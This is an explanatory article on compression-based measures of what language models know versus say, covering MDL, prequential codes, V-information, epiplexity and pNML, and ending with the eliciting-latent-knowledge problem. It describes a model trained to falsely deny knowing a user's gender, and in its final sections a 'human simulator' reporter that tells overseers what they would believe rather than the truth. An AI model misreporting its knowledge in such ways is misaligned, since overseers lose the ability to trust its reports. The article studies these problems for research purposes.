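# Compression-based measures of what a language model knows and what it merely says

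## Knowing, saying and code length

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. A program builds an answer by using these probabilities to pick one token after another. The answer can leave out information contained in earlier stages of the computation, and it can be fluent even when the network has no information to support it. Compression-based measures examine this mismatch between what the network contains and what its answers state. They use description length, the number of bits needed to write down a set of data, such as the right answers to a thousand questions, with the model's help. Fewer bits mean that the model has contributed more.

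LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023, shows the mismatch. When researchers asked it what happens to the menstrual cycles of women who live together, it answered that they synchronize. Many people believe this, but the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. The question comes from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that target popular misconceptions. LLaMA-7B answered fewer than a third of them truthfully.

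In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied the activations of the same model, LLaMA-7B. Activations are the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. The researchers made 5,918 pairs, each joining one of the benchmark's questions to a true or false answer, and recorded the model's activations on each pair. They then trained probes on four fifths of the pairs. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed; here the property was whether the answer was true. On the remaining fifth, the best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

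The two percentages are not directly comparable, because writing a true answer is harder than sorting supplied ones, and the probe had learned from thousands of labelled examples. The 83.3% is also an average over many questions, so it does not show that the probe got the one about menstrual cycles right. Still, the activations clearly contained information about truth that the model's answers did not show. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in 11 models from five families, again with supplied answers.

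*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short overview of the problem by the research group EleutherAI, suggests that a network carrying such information can still produce the false answer because of its training task. Models learn to continue text that people wrote, and people often say false things, so the most likely continuation of a text may not be true.

### Latent knowledge and elicitation

Li and colleagues put "know" and "say" in quotation marks, with good reason, because one can measure the gap between them without settling whether a network has beliefs. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) say that a model knows a property to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the activations, and expresses the property to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) sets a stricter test for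 what it calls hidden knowledge, requiring that some function of the model's internals rank candidate answers more accurately than any function of its outputs.

Both definitions leave open whether the model uses the information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) start with information that the model does use. They trained one model to write replies that fit a female user while denying, when asked, that it knew the user's gender. This false denial matters because the information shapes the replies. A probe, by contrast, may detect a pattern in the activations that has no effect on the model's output. Latent knowledge is the usual term for information that a model has, and uses or could use, but does not state when asked.

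Elicitation means bringing out knowledge or a skill that a model already has, rather than teaching it something new. The phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical model that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera so that the picture looks fine, and the model correctly predicts that picture, something in the model must represent the tampering. The difficulty is to train a component that reports such facts rather than what a human viewer would believe.

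Eliciting a skill is hard to distinguish from teaching it. Both are commonly done by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent skill and a model without it can get the same score before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning can raise the score of either. Accuracy before and after may therefore look alike in the two cases. The number of bits the model had to take from the training data is a more promising measure.

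A model's output probabilities can also reveal knowledge that its answers don't, and they can be checked before anyone examines the network's internals. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 whenever a conclusion is valid and 0.85 whenever it is not. If it always outputs its likelier answer, it will say "yes" every time, and a person who reads only the answers will conclude that it cannot tell the cases apart, even though its probabilities separate them perfectly. Villuri and colleagues describe a small model that behaved much like this on 1,200 logic questions, half of which called for "no", and they warn that much supposedly hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. Description length also uses probabilities, so it registers differences that accuracy misses. Even if it proves to be a principled measure of what a model knows, it may not help anyone get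 truthful answers out of the model.

### Why a probability is a code length

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. A sender needs three bits to say which of eight equally likely things happened, because three bits have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each thing has probability 1/8, and −log₂(1/8) = 3, where log₂ x is the power of 2 that gives x.

When some outcomes are more likely than others, the sender can save bits. Suppose there are four possible messages, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The sender could use two bits for each, but could also write 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends, and the average message now takes 1.75 bits. The length of each codeword is again exactly −log₂ of its message's probability.

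If the codeword for A is 0, no other codeword may begin with 0, so A uses up half of all possible bit strings. In general, a codeword of length ℓ uses up a share 2^−ℓ of the strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1, a rule known as Kraft's inequality. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, as a result, every such code corresponds to an assignment of probabilities, and every probability distribution yields a code whose lengths equal −log₂ p to within one bit. This means that any method of prediction can be used to compress data, and vice versa.

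The ideal code length is rarely a whole number of bits. An event with probability 0.9, for example, has an ideal length of about 0.15 bits, but only whole bits can be sent. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) explains that arithmetic coding keeps the overhead small by encoding an entire sequence as a single long codeword. Researchers who use these measures on language models usually add up the ideal lengths without sending anything.

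The code length of an outcome is the number of bits needed to encode it with a model's probabilities, and it equals −log₂ of the probability the model gave that outcome. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the code length is one bit. At 0.99 it is about 0.014 bits, and at 0.01 it is about 6.6 bits. The correct answer therefore takes many more bits to encode when the model is confidently wrong than when it is undecided.

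Developers already train language models to make this number small. The standard training objective, cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next in the training text. Most software uses the natural logarithm, which gives the loss in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token therefore needs about 2.89 bits per token, so its predictions could be used to compress a text of a million tokens to about 2.9 million bits, or 360 kilobytes. If further training lowers the loss on that text, the file shrinks in proportion. On average, though, no code can go below the entropy of the source, which is the unpredictability that remains even for somebody who knows the true probabilities.

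The 360 kilobytes also exclude the model, which is needed to decode the file. LLaMA-7B takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

### The minimum description length principle

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978. The principle is to prefer the hypothesis that gives the shortest total encoding of hypothesis and data together, so the length of the hypothesis also counts. It rests on the idea that learning something about data means finding regularity in it, and that any regularity makes a shorter description possible.

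Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability no description of it is much shorter than the sequence itself. The third looks disorderly but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, which alone lets a good code store it in roughly 7,200 bits. One could define regularity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data, known as Kolmogorov complexity. But no procedure can find that program for every dataset, so practical versions of MDL use a restricted set of codes whose lengths one can compute.

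The oldest practical version is the two-part code. The sender first describes a model M and then describes the data D with the model's help, at a total cost of

L(M) + L(D|M) bits.

Curve fitting shows the trade-off between the two terms. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, which leaves no errors to encode, but the sender must encode many coefficients. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors. The curve with the smallest sum is usually somewhere in between, and it also tends to predict new points well.

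If a model gives probabilities, L(D|M) is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the data. L(M) is harder to define, because the same hypothesis may be short in one code and very long in another. Grünwald warns that the procedure can become arbitrary unless something constrains the choice of code. For neural networks, simply listing the parameters gives a code too long to be useful. A probe with 1,000 weights at 16 bits each needs 16,000 bits, but sending 1,000 yes/no labels directly, without the probe, takes only 1,000 bits.

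### Sending labels one at a time

These codes can be applied to language models through a communication game. A sender and a receiver both have the inputs, such as a model's activations for 1,000 statements. Only the sender has the labels, which record whether each statement is true. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible.

The uniform code treats all K possible labels as equally likely and uses log₂ K bits for each, or n log₂ K bits for n labels. For 1,000 yes/no labels this comes to 1,000 bits, the usual baseline for measuring compression. This baseline is fair only when the labels are roughly balanced. If 900 of the 1,000 were "yes", a code based only on that imbalance, without using the inputs, would need about 469 bits, and that reduction should not be attributed to the activations.

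The variational code makes a two-part code workable for neural networks by sending a probability distribution over the probe's weights instead of their exact values, so weights whose precise values hardly matter take few bits. The code's length is the divergence of that distribution from one agreed in advance, plus the expected code length of the labels.

The prequential code, also known as the online code, does not require sending the model. "Prequential" is a contraction of "predictive sequential". In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid argued for judging forecasters by how well they predict each observation from the ones before it. The same year, Rissanen realised that a one-part code could avoid the problem of describing the hypothesis.

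1. Sender and receiver start with identical copies of a predictor. They agree on everything that affects its training, down to the random seed.
2. The predictor gives probabilities for the first label. The sender encodes the true label with them, at a cost of −log₂ p bits. The receiver can compute the same probabilities, and so can decode it.
3. Both now have the first label, and each trains their own copy on it. Because they train in exactly the same way, the copies stay identical.
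4. The updated predictor gives probabilities for the second label, the sender encodes that one, both train again, and they continue to the end of the list.

If p with the subscript i−1 stands for the predictor after training on the first i−1 labels, the total is

L = −Σ log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ its label, and the sum runs over all n labels. Retraining after every label is slow, so Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, sent the labels in blocks of growing size. The first block goes by the uniform code. Both parties train a probe on it, use that probe for the second block, train a new one on everything so far, and so on.

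At the end, the receiver has every label and a trained predictor identical to the sender's, although the sender never transmitted any weights. The model's code length is included in that of the labels sent early, when the predictor was still poor. Yang and colleagues measure it as the prequential length minus the code length of the same labels under the fully trained predictor. Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the expected code length of the same number of new labels, which gives the excess description length they use to study fine-tuning.

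The code length excludes anything the two parties share at the start. If they start with a pretrained language model, what it learned in pretraining adds nothing to the code length, and labels it can already predict add almost nothing, from the first one onward. This makes the prequential code appealing as a measure of the information a model already has. However, the result depends on the training procedure as well as the model, and even on the order of the labels. A badly chosen learning rate can make the code long even when the model has the information.

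### A worked example

Suppose researchers have 1,000 yes/no labels, half of them "yes", and two representations of the same inputs, A and B. A representation is the list of activations a model produces for an input, so A and B might come from two different models or from two layers of one model. The researchers train the same kind of probe on each representation and record the prequential code length in four blocks. The figures are invented for illustration.

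| Labels | A: bits per label | A: bits in block | B: bits per label | B: bits in block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Total | | 330 | | 430 |

Both totals are far below the 1,000 bits of the uniform code, so both representations carry information about the property. The finished probes are equally good. At 0.2 bits per label, each gives the correct label a probability of about 0.87 (a geometric average), so a test of the finished probes alone would show no difference between A and B. Their code lengths differ by 100 bits, and all of that difference arises between the 101st and the 400th label. After a hundred examples, the probe on A needs half as many bits per label as it did at the start, while the probe on B needs almost as many as before. Voita and Titov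 write that code length reflects both a probe's final quality and the "amount of effort" needed to reach it. By that standard, A makes the property easier to learn.

The same gap looks less striking in a larger dataset. If both probes continued at 0.2 bits per label up to 10,000 labels, the totals would be 2,130 and 2,230 bits. The gap would still be 100 bits, but that would be less than 5% of either total. A compression ratio therefore means little without the number of labels.

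The rate of 0.2 bits per label holds only as long as the new questions resemble the old ones. Probes for truth are sensitive to distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to fit or measure something and the data it is later applied to. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and applied them to other sets of questions, most did little better than chance. On such questions the code length could rise back to one bit per label. It could even exceed one bit, because a label takes more bits to encode when the probe is confidently wrong than when it gives both answers equal probability.

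## What a code length can say about knowledge and uncertainty

The code lengths in the worked example depended on the kind of probe, how the researchers trained it and how many labels they sent. Ideally, a measure of what a model knows should depend on none of these. Kolmogorov complexity comes closest to that ideal, but nobody can compute it, and the practical alternatives all limit the reader in some way.

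### The shortest program

To define the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. Then

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where p is any program that prints x and then stops. The conditional version, K(x|y), lets the program read a second string y for free. This suggests a definition of the information in a model. If x lists the correct answers to a thousand questions and θ stands for the model's weights, then K(x) − K(x|θ) is the number of bits that access to the model saves. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use a difference of this kind, with a target score in place of an exact list of answers.

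As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recall in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, replacing U with another universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The constant is negligible for a terabyte of text. But a thousand yes/no labels take only 1,000 bits uncompressed, and a program that translates between two programming languages can easily be longer than that. On datasets of the size that probing studies use, the choice of computer could outweigh the effect under study.

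A more serious problem is that K is uncomputable. One could try every program in order of length, but some never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that any given formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, even though nearly all long strings have a complexity close to their full length. Chaitin later estimated that L is often no more than a few thousand bits.

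Even if these problems were solved, K would be a poor measure of knowledge because it ignores running time. A short program counts even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. Random strings also have the highest complexity, so a high K may indicate either rich content or noise.

### What a limited reader can extract

Claude Shannon's information theory has a quantity that sounds more suitable, the mutual information between two variables X and Y:

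I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the average number of bits needed to encode Y using its true probabilities, and H(Y|X) is the average number needed when X is already known. Let X be a model's activations for a statement and Y the statement's truth or falsity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, preserves everything in its input if we treat the activations as exact real numbers. The statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false whoever reads it, so the statement alone determines the label. Activations from which the statement can be recovered therefore determine the label too. If half the statements are true, the mutual information between X and Y is one bit, the maximum. Any network that preserves its input gets this score, including one that has learned nothing about Australia.

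Mutual information fails here because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an enemy's encrypted messages. Once intercepted, the messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but they are useless to an analyst who cannot decrypt them.

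Their alternative, usable information or V-information, begins with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the reader may use. V might contain all linear classifiers, for instance. It must also include predictors that ignore the input, so that extra data can never hurt. The definitions are

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can reach,

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

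where ∅ means that the predictor gets no input. If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information again. If V contains only linear classifiers, the labels are balanced and the best classifier needs 0.2 bits per label, the activations hold 0.8 bits of usable information per label.

Under Shannon's definition, no processing of X can increase its information about Y, a rule called the data processing inequality. V-information rightly violates this rule, because it measures usable information, which processing can increase. Decrypting a message gives an analyst more usable information, and a network's middle layers may make the truth of a statement far easier to read than it was in the raw text. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to language datasets, explains that such processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. V-information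 also depends on direction, because computing Y from X may be easy while computing X from Y is practically impossible. Researchers can estimate V-information from samples. For a family of limited complexity whose predictions are never too extreme, the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples.

The result depends on the predictor family V, which the researcher chooses. A family that is too weak will miss information, and one that is powerful enough could work out the answers from the text alone, in which case little of the result could be credited to the model. V-information also doesn't measure how hard it is to find the predictor. Representations A and B in the worked example have the same usable information because both ended at 0.2 bits per label, although the probe on A learned from far fewer examples. Finzi and colleagues make the related criticism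 that the family limits the computation a predictor may use but not the computation needed to find it.

### Structure and noise under a compute limit

Finzi and colleagues put one limit on both. They consider programs P that can assign probabilities to data X, and draw samples of it, within T steps. Among these they look for the program with the shortest two-part code:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

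where |P| is the program's length and E stands for the average over X. They then give each part of the code its own name. The length of the best program, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity". The remainder, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that a reader with limited computing power can learn, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks like noise to that reader.

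A million coin tosses have about a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a one-line program that gives each side probability 1/2 is already optimal. A million alternating 0s and 1s have little of either. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, their Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, and their Kolmogorov complexity is also small, since the generator and the seed together print the whole sequence. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for a fast algorithm without the seed, the sequence has close to a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as most of modern cryptography does.

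Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers trained neural networks and estimated how many bits the training had put into them. Their simpler estimate, which Yang and colleagues also use, is the prequential code length minus the code length under the finished model. A more rigorous method trains a student network on text sampled from a teacher network and counts only the bits needed to steer the student towards the teacher. This method takes two to ten times as long. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

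In one experiment, language models had to predict the results of simple rules, all about equally short, that repeatedly update a row of black and white cells. The models learned the regular stripes from one rule almost at once. They never learned to predict the patterns from another, so nearly all the information in those patterns counted as noise. They kept getting better at predicting the patterns from a third, rule 54, throughout training, and those patterns had by far the most epiplexity.

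The boldest claim is that epiplexity helps explain which training data prepare a model for new tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, either the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. The second format is harder because the model has to infer how the game reached that position. It also had higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of model did equally well on chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder format were clearly more accurate at evaluating which side had the better position. Across types of data, web text had the most epiplexity and a set of small images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images counted as noise. This fits the observation that training on text transfers more widely than training on images. But the evidence is a handful of correlations,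 and Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular new task.

Epiplexity has two weaknesses as a measure of what a model knows. It measures how much structure a model learns, regardless of content, so a model could absorb as many bits from a library of folk remedies as from a medical textbook. It can also fall as understanding improves. With enough computation on rule 54, a model that worked through the steps one by one suddenly did better than one that predicted the end result directly, probably because it had found the simple rule. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply, because the earlier models had relied on many approximations, which took more bits.

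### Three kinds of uncertainty

All these measures average over many items. To judge a single answer, researchers often use its surprisal, which is the answer's code length under the model that gave it. Suppose somebody asks three models for the capital of Australia.

| | Probabilities | Surprisal of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two good wordings | "Canberra" 0.5, "It's Canberra" 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Two rival answers | "Canberra" 0.5, "Sydney" 0.5 | 1 bit |
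| A confident falsehood | "Sydney" 0.9 | 0.15 bits |

The first model has the right answer and the second is guessing, yet their surprisals are equal. The third model is wrong and has the lowest surprisal. Surprisal therefore doesn't show whether a model is unsure of the answer or only of how to word it, or whether a confident answer is true.

The first confusion affects every code length for free text. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs 0.54 bits per byte on a difficult collection of texts. Some of that comes from what the model doesn't know, and some from the freedom any writer has in continuing a sentence, which no amount of knowledge would remove. We can't tell the proportions from the total. Semantic entropy addresses this for short answers by grouping a model's answers by meaning before measuring how spread out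 they are. The two Canberra wordings then form a single group with probability 1 and no uncertainty, while Canberra and Sydney remain separate groups, with one bit of uncertainty between them. *A new approach to identify LLM hallucinations*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a similar filter for longer texts, which discards uncertainty about synonyms and about the order of facts in a biography.

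Grouping answers by meaning does not help detect confident falsehoods. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then changed the setting slightly, for instance by presenting the question as a request from a child with a school project, and kept the cases in which the answer became wrong. For each measure of certainty, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it, and this held for semantic entropy as well as plain probability. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, about a fifth of these errors began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.9, or a surprisal of at most 0.15 bits. Low surprisal therefore did not reveal that the model had failed to give a right answer it could produce.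 The models in the study date from 2024 and have at most 27 billion parameters, but the larger of two Gemma models did no better than the smaller.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that entropy alone also cannot distinguish an honest refusal from a confident correct answer, because a model trained to say "I don't know" says it with high confidence. Surprisal is still useful for ranking answers by risk. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) reports that the surprisal of the most likely output matches or beats more elaborate measures of uncertainty. This ranking works because models are more often wrong when they are unsure, though the errors that Simhi and colleagues collected are exceptions.

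If researchers already know the correct answer, they can encode that instead. The third model assigns "Canberra" a probability of at most 0.1, so encoding it takes at least 3.3 bits, which makes the model's error obvious. This does not help with questions nobody can answer yet.

### Confidence that the data support

A probability of 0.95 may rest on thousands of similar training examples or on none. Predictive normalised maximum likelihood (pNML) tries to tell these apart by checking how easily the training procedure could have reached the opposite conclusion. For a new input x:

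1. Add x to the training data with one of the possible labels, y.
2. Find the model that best fits the enlarged data, and note the probability p_y(y|x) that it gives to the label just added.
3. Do the same for every other label, and divide by the sum.

The resulting probability is

q(y|x) = p_y(y|x) / Σ p_y′(y′|x),

with the sum running over all possible labels y′. The logarithm of that sum, the regret, is the number of extra bits that the method pays compared with a "genie" who knows the right label in advance but must use a model of the same kind. No other method has a smaller worst-case regret. *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data* (2018), which developed pNML for supervised learning, proposes the regret as a measure of how far one can trust a particular prediction.

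For a yes/no question, the model is refitted twice, once with "yes" added to the data and once with "no". If the first refit gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "no" 0.1, the sum is 1 and the regret is zero, because one more example could not change the prediction. If the refits instead give 0.95 to "yes" and 0.85 to "no", the sum is 1.8 and the regret is 0.85 bits. Dividing by the sum then lowers the confidence in "yes" from 0.95 to 0.53.

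The method works poorly for large networks because they can fit almost any single label. *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (2020) explains that the refitted models give each label a probability near 1, which makes every prediction uniform, even for inputs that resemble the training data. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, the regret becomes infinite. *Deep pNML* (2019) works around this by allowing only small adjustments to a trained network. *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) instead refits a single layer, and uses this to recognise inputs unlike the training data.

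As of December 2026, there appears to be no published trial of pNML on a language model. One obstacle is computation, since each candidate answer requires another round of fitting, and an open-ended question has no short list of candidates. The theory of the parent method, normalised maximum likelihood, is also still being extended to much simpler models. *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models* (Lau and Choi, 2026) extends it to sparse forms of regression and classification. Using yes/no questions and refitting only a small layer would make a trial feasible. But even a successful trial would measure how much support an answer has in the training data, and a popular misconception has plenty of support there. Adding one example that contradicts the misconception would hardly change the model, so the regret would be low.

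### Every measurement is an upper bound

Whichever definition we use, a measured code length is only an upper bound on the shortest possible one, because a shorter code may exist. Failing to find a short code is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

Successful compression is strong evidence that some regularity exists, though not necessarily the one researchers were looking for. A code fixed in advance has at most a 2^−c chance of shortening a list of random coin-toss labels by c bits or more. A saving of just 20 bits on 1,000 labels would therefore happen by luck less than once in a million trials.

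Failure to find a short code is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the information. The probe may be the wrong kind, there may be too few examples, or the information may be in a form that the reader cannot decode, just as an analyst without the key cannot read encrypted messages. Chaitin's theorem rules out a general way around this, because beyond a few thousand bits no proof can establish that a given string has no shorter description.

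When the baseline is known exactly, a measured code length still gives a lower bound on usable information. Balanced yes/no labels take one bit each without any input, so if a predictor needs 0.4 bits per label on new data, the activations hold at least 0.6 bits of usable information per label, apart from sampling error. Comparisons between two measured lengths are less reliable, because the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. If a set of answers takes 900 bits without a language model and 300 bits with it, the model seems to contribute 600 bits. But a better code might need only 500 bits without the model, which would reduce the contribution to 200, or only 100 bits with it, which would raise the contribution to 800. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their simpler estimate of epiplexity, and it affects any attempt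 to measure a model's knowledge by the bits it saves.

### Compression and understanding

Even a perfect code would leave open whether a system that compresses data well understands what the data are about. Chaitin thought that such a system does, writing that "comprehension is compression", and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended a similar identity in 2018. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) accept a close link between understanding and compression but reject the identity. They begin by comparing two ways to shorten Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary observations. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of these observations to three laws, while a stenographer could copy the catalogue out in shorthand without learning anything about planets.

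On their account, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts relate. Such a model makes the domain predictable, and there is no need to store what can be predicted, so compression is a by-product of understanding.

The obvious objection is that a .zip program compresses text without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program does respond to structure, but only shallow structure, such as repeated strings and common letters. Other researchers have turned an ordinary file compressor into a crude text generator. The stenographer likewise exploits real patterns, but only in Brahe's notation. The shorthand might work on another catalogue in the same notation, but it will never predict the position of Venus. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression alone does not determine what a system has understood, because very different structures can compress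 the same data.

The reply keeps the link between compression and understanding only by weakening it. If sensitivity to repeated strings is enough, every compressor understands something, and the word "understanding" no longer sets Kepler apart. It is still useful to ask which structure a system has captured.

An objection from the other side is that some understanding is hard to state compactly. An experienced chicken sexer can sort day-old chicks without being able to say how. Queloz and Beckmann allow mental models to be partly tacit, and they argue that people prefer short, explicit principles largely because they have to show others what they understand and teach it to them. A network trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, so it may end up with what they call opaque understanding, in which an accurate model is too large and tangled for anyone to read.

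The structure that lets a language model compress text may be that of the world or that of what people write about it. For example, a model of popular belief might compress online discussions of menstrual cycles better than a model of the biology would.

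## Why a short description need not be an honest one

The same ambiguity arises when researchers train a component to answer questions about what a model knows. If people supply the training answers, the component may learn to report either the facts or what people believe. Preferring short descriptions does not reliably favour the facts. This difficulty is central to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

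### The guarded diamond

In the thought experiment, a security camera watches a diamond in an automated vault. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people, so an AI system runs it. The system uses a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many possible series of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest.

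Some plans are too intricate for anyone to follow. One might end with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a picture of it in front of the camera. To learn what the predictor represents about such tricks, Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on situations simple enough that they know the answers, then rely on it in situations they cannot judge.

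This training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's representation of the room and describes its location in human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond's matter is and answers "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person watching would conclude, and reports that.

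On the training questions, people know what happened, so their conclusions are true and the two reporters give identical answers. Encoding the labels therefore takes the same number of bits with either reporter. The reporters differ only when tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and nobody can label those cases correctly.

Better training data would help, but perhaps not enough. A person could operate the vault, devise tricks that fool other people, and label the results truthfully. AI assistants could help people understand more of what happens in the vault. But a reporter could then simulate the best-informed person this process produces, and it would still be wrong wherever the predictor represents facts that person doesn't know. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the training objective needs an extra term to favour the direct translator even when both reporters fit the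 data equally well. Description length is a natural candidate for that term.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" evaluates training methods through an exchange between a "builder", who proposes a method, and a "breaker", who tries to describe a predictor for which that method would select a dishonest reporter. One coherent counterexample defeats the proposal, however unlikely it is in practice. These arguments therefore show which methods lack a guarantee, but not whether those methods fail on real networks. Researchers have begun to test that on models trained to misreport.

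### The price of a wrong label

The two reporters stop being equal when people make mistakes, because a human simulator can reproduce those mistakes. MDL can quantify the simulator's advantage.

Suppose people label 100,000 yes/no answers and get 1% of them wrong. The figures are invented for illustration. A direct translator cannot predict which labels are wrong, so the best it can do is to give each true answer a probability of 0.99. Encoding the labels then costs

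1,000 × log₂(1/0.01) + 99,000 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 6,644 + 1,435 ≈ 8,080 bits.

A human simulator that predicts every labeling mistake can encode the same labels in almost no bits. The two-part code also counts the length of the reporter's description, so MDL selects the human simulator if its description is less than 8,080 bits longer than the translator's. This is about a kilobyte, or some 500 parameters at 16 bits each. If the human simulator's description is shorter than the translator's, MDL selects it even when the labels contain no mistakes.

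More data of the same quality increases the translator's disadvantage. With a million labels and the same error rate, the translator needs about 80,800 extra bits, while the lengths of the two reporters stay the same. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% reduces the extra bits for 100,000 labels to about 1,140.

Only predictable mistakes give the human simulator an advantage, though. If the errors are random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, the simulator cannot predict them either and needs the same 8,080 bits. If it predicts half of them, it still needs about 4,540 bits, and its advantage shrinks to about 3,540. Popular misconceptions are the worst kind of error here because many people make them in the same way.

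Christiano and colleagues expect labelling errors to be the easier part of the problem. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another one is better, training an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that most affect which reporter is selected in training. The calculation supports rechecking, because a direct translator needs 6.6 bits to encode each wrong label and about 0.014 for each right one. But a reporter that already simulates people assigns the wrong labels high probability, so its code lengths would not reveal them.

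### Penalising length and computation

With perfect labels, the choice between reporters depends on the reporters themselves. A penalty on complexity seems at first to favour honesty, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while a direct translator only needs to locate each human concept in the predictor.

The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world very differently from people. If it models the world as atoms or quantum fields, the translator needs long instructions to find "a person in the room" among them. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit on how long these instructions can get as the predictor grows. The human simulator's length depends on the human model, so it does not have to grow with the predictor. Once the predictor is large enough, the penalty therefore selects the human simulator.

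One worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. A reporter that translates cells into objects must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and the length of that list grows in proportion to the number of cells. A reporter that simulates the people needs only the rules by which the objects seem to behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the reporter that simulates people has the shorter description.

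The counterexample is weaker if people also learn more as computing power grows, especially with AI assistants, because a simulator of them would then have to grow too. But it still holds if the translator grows faster than the simulator.

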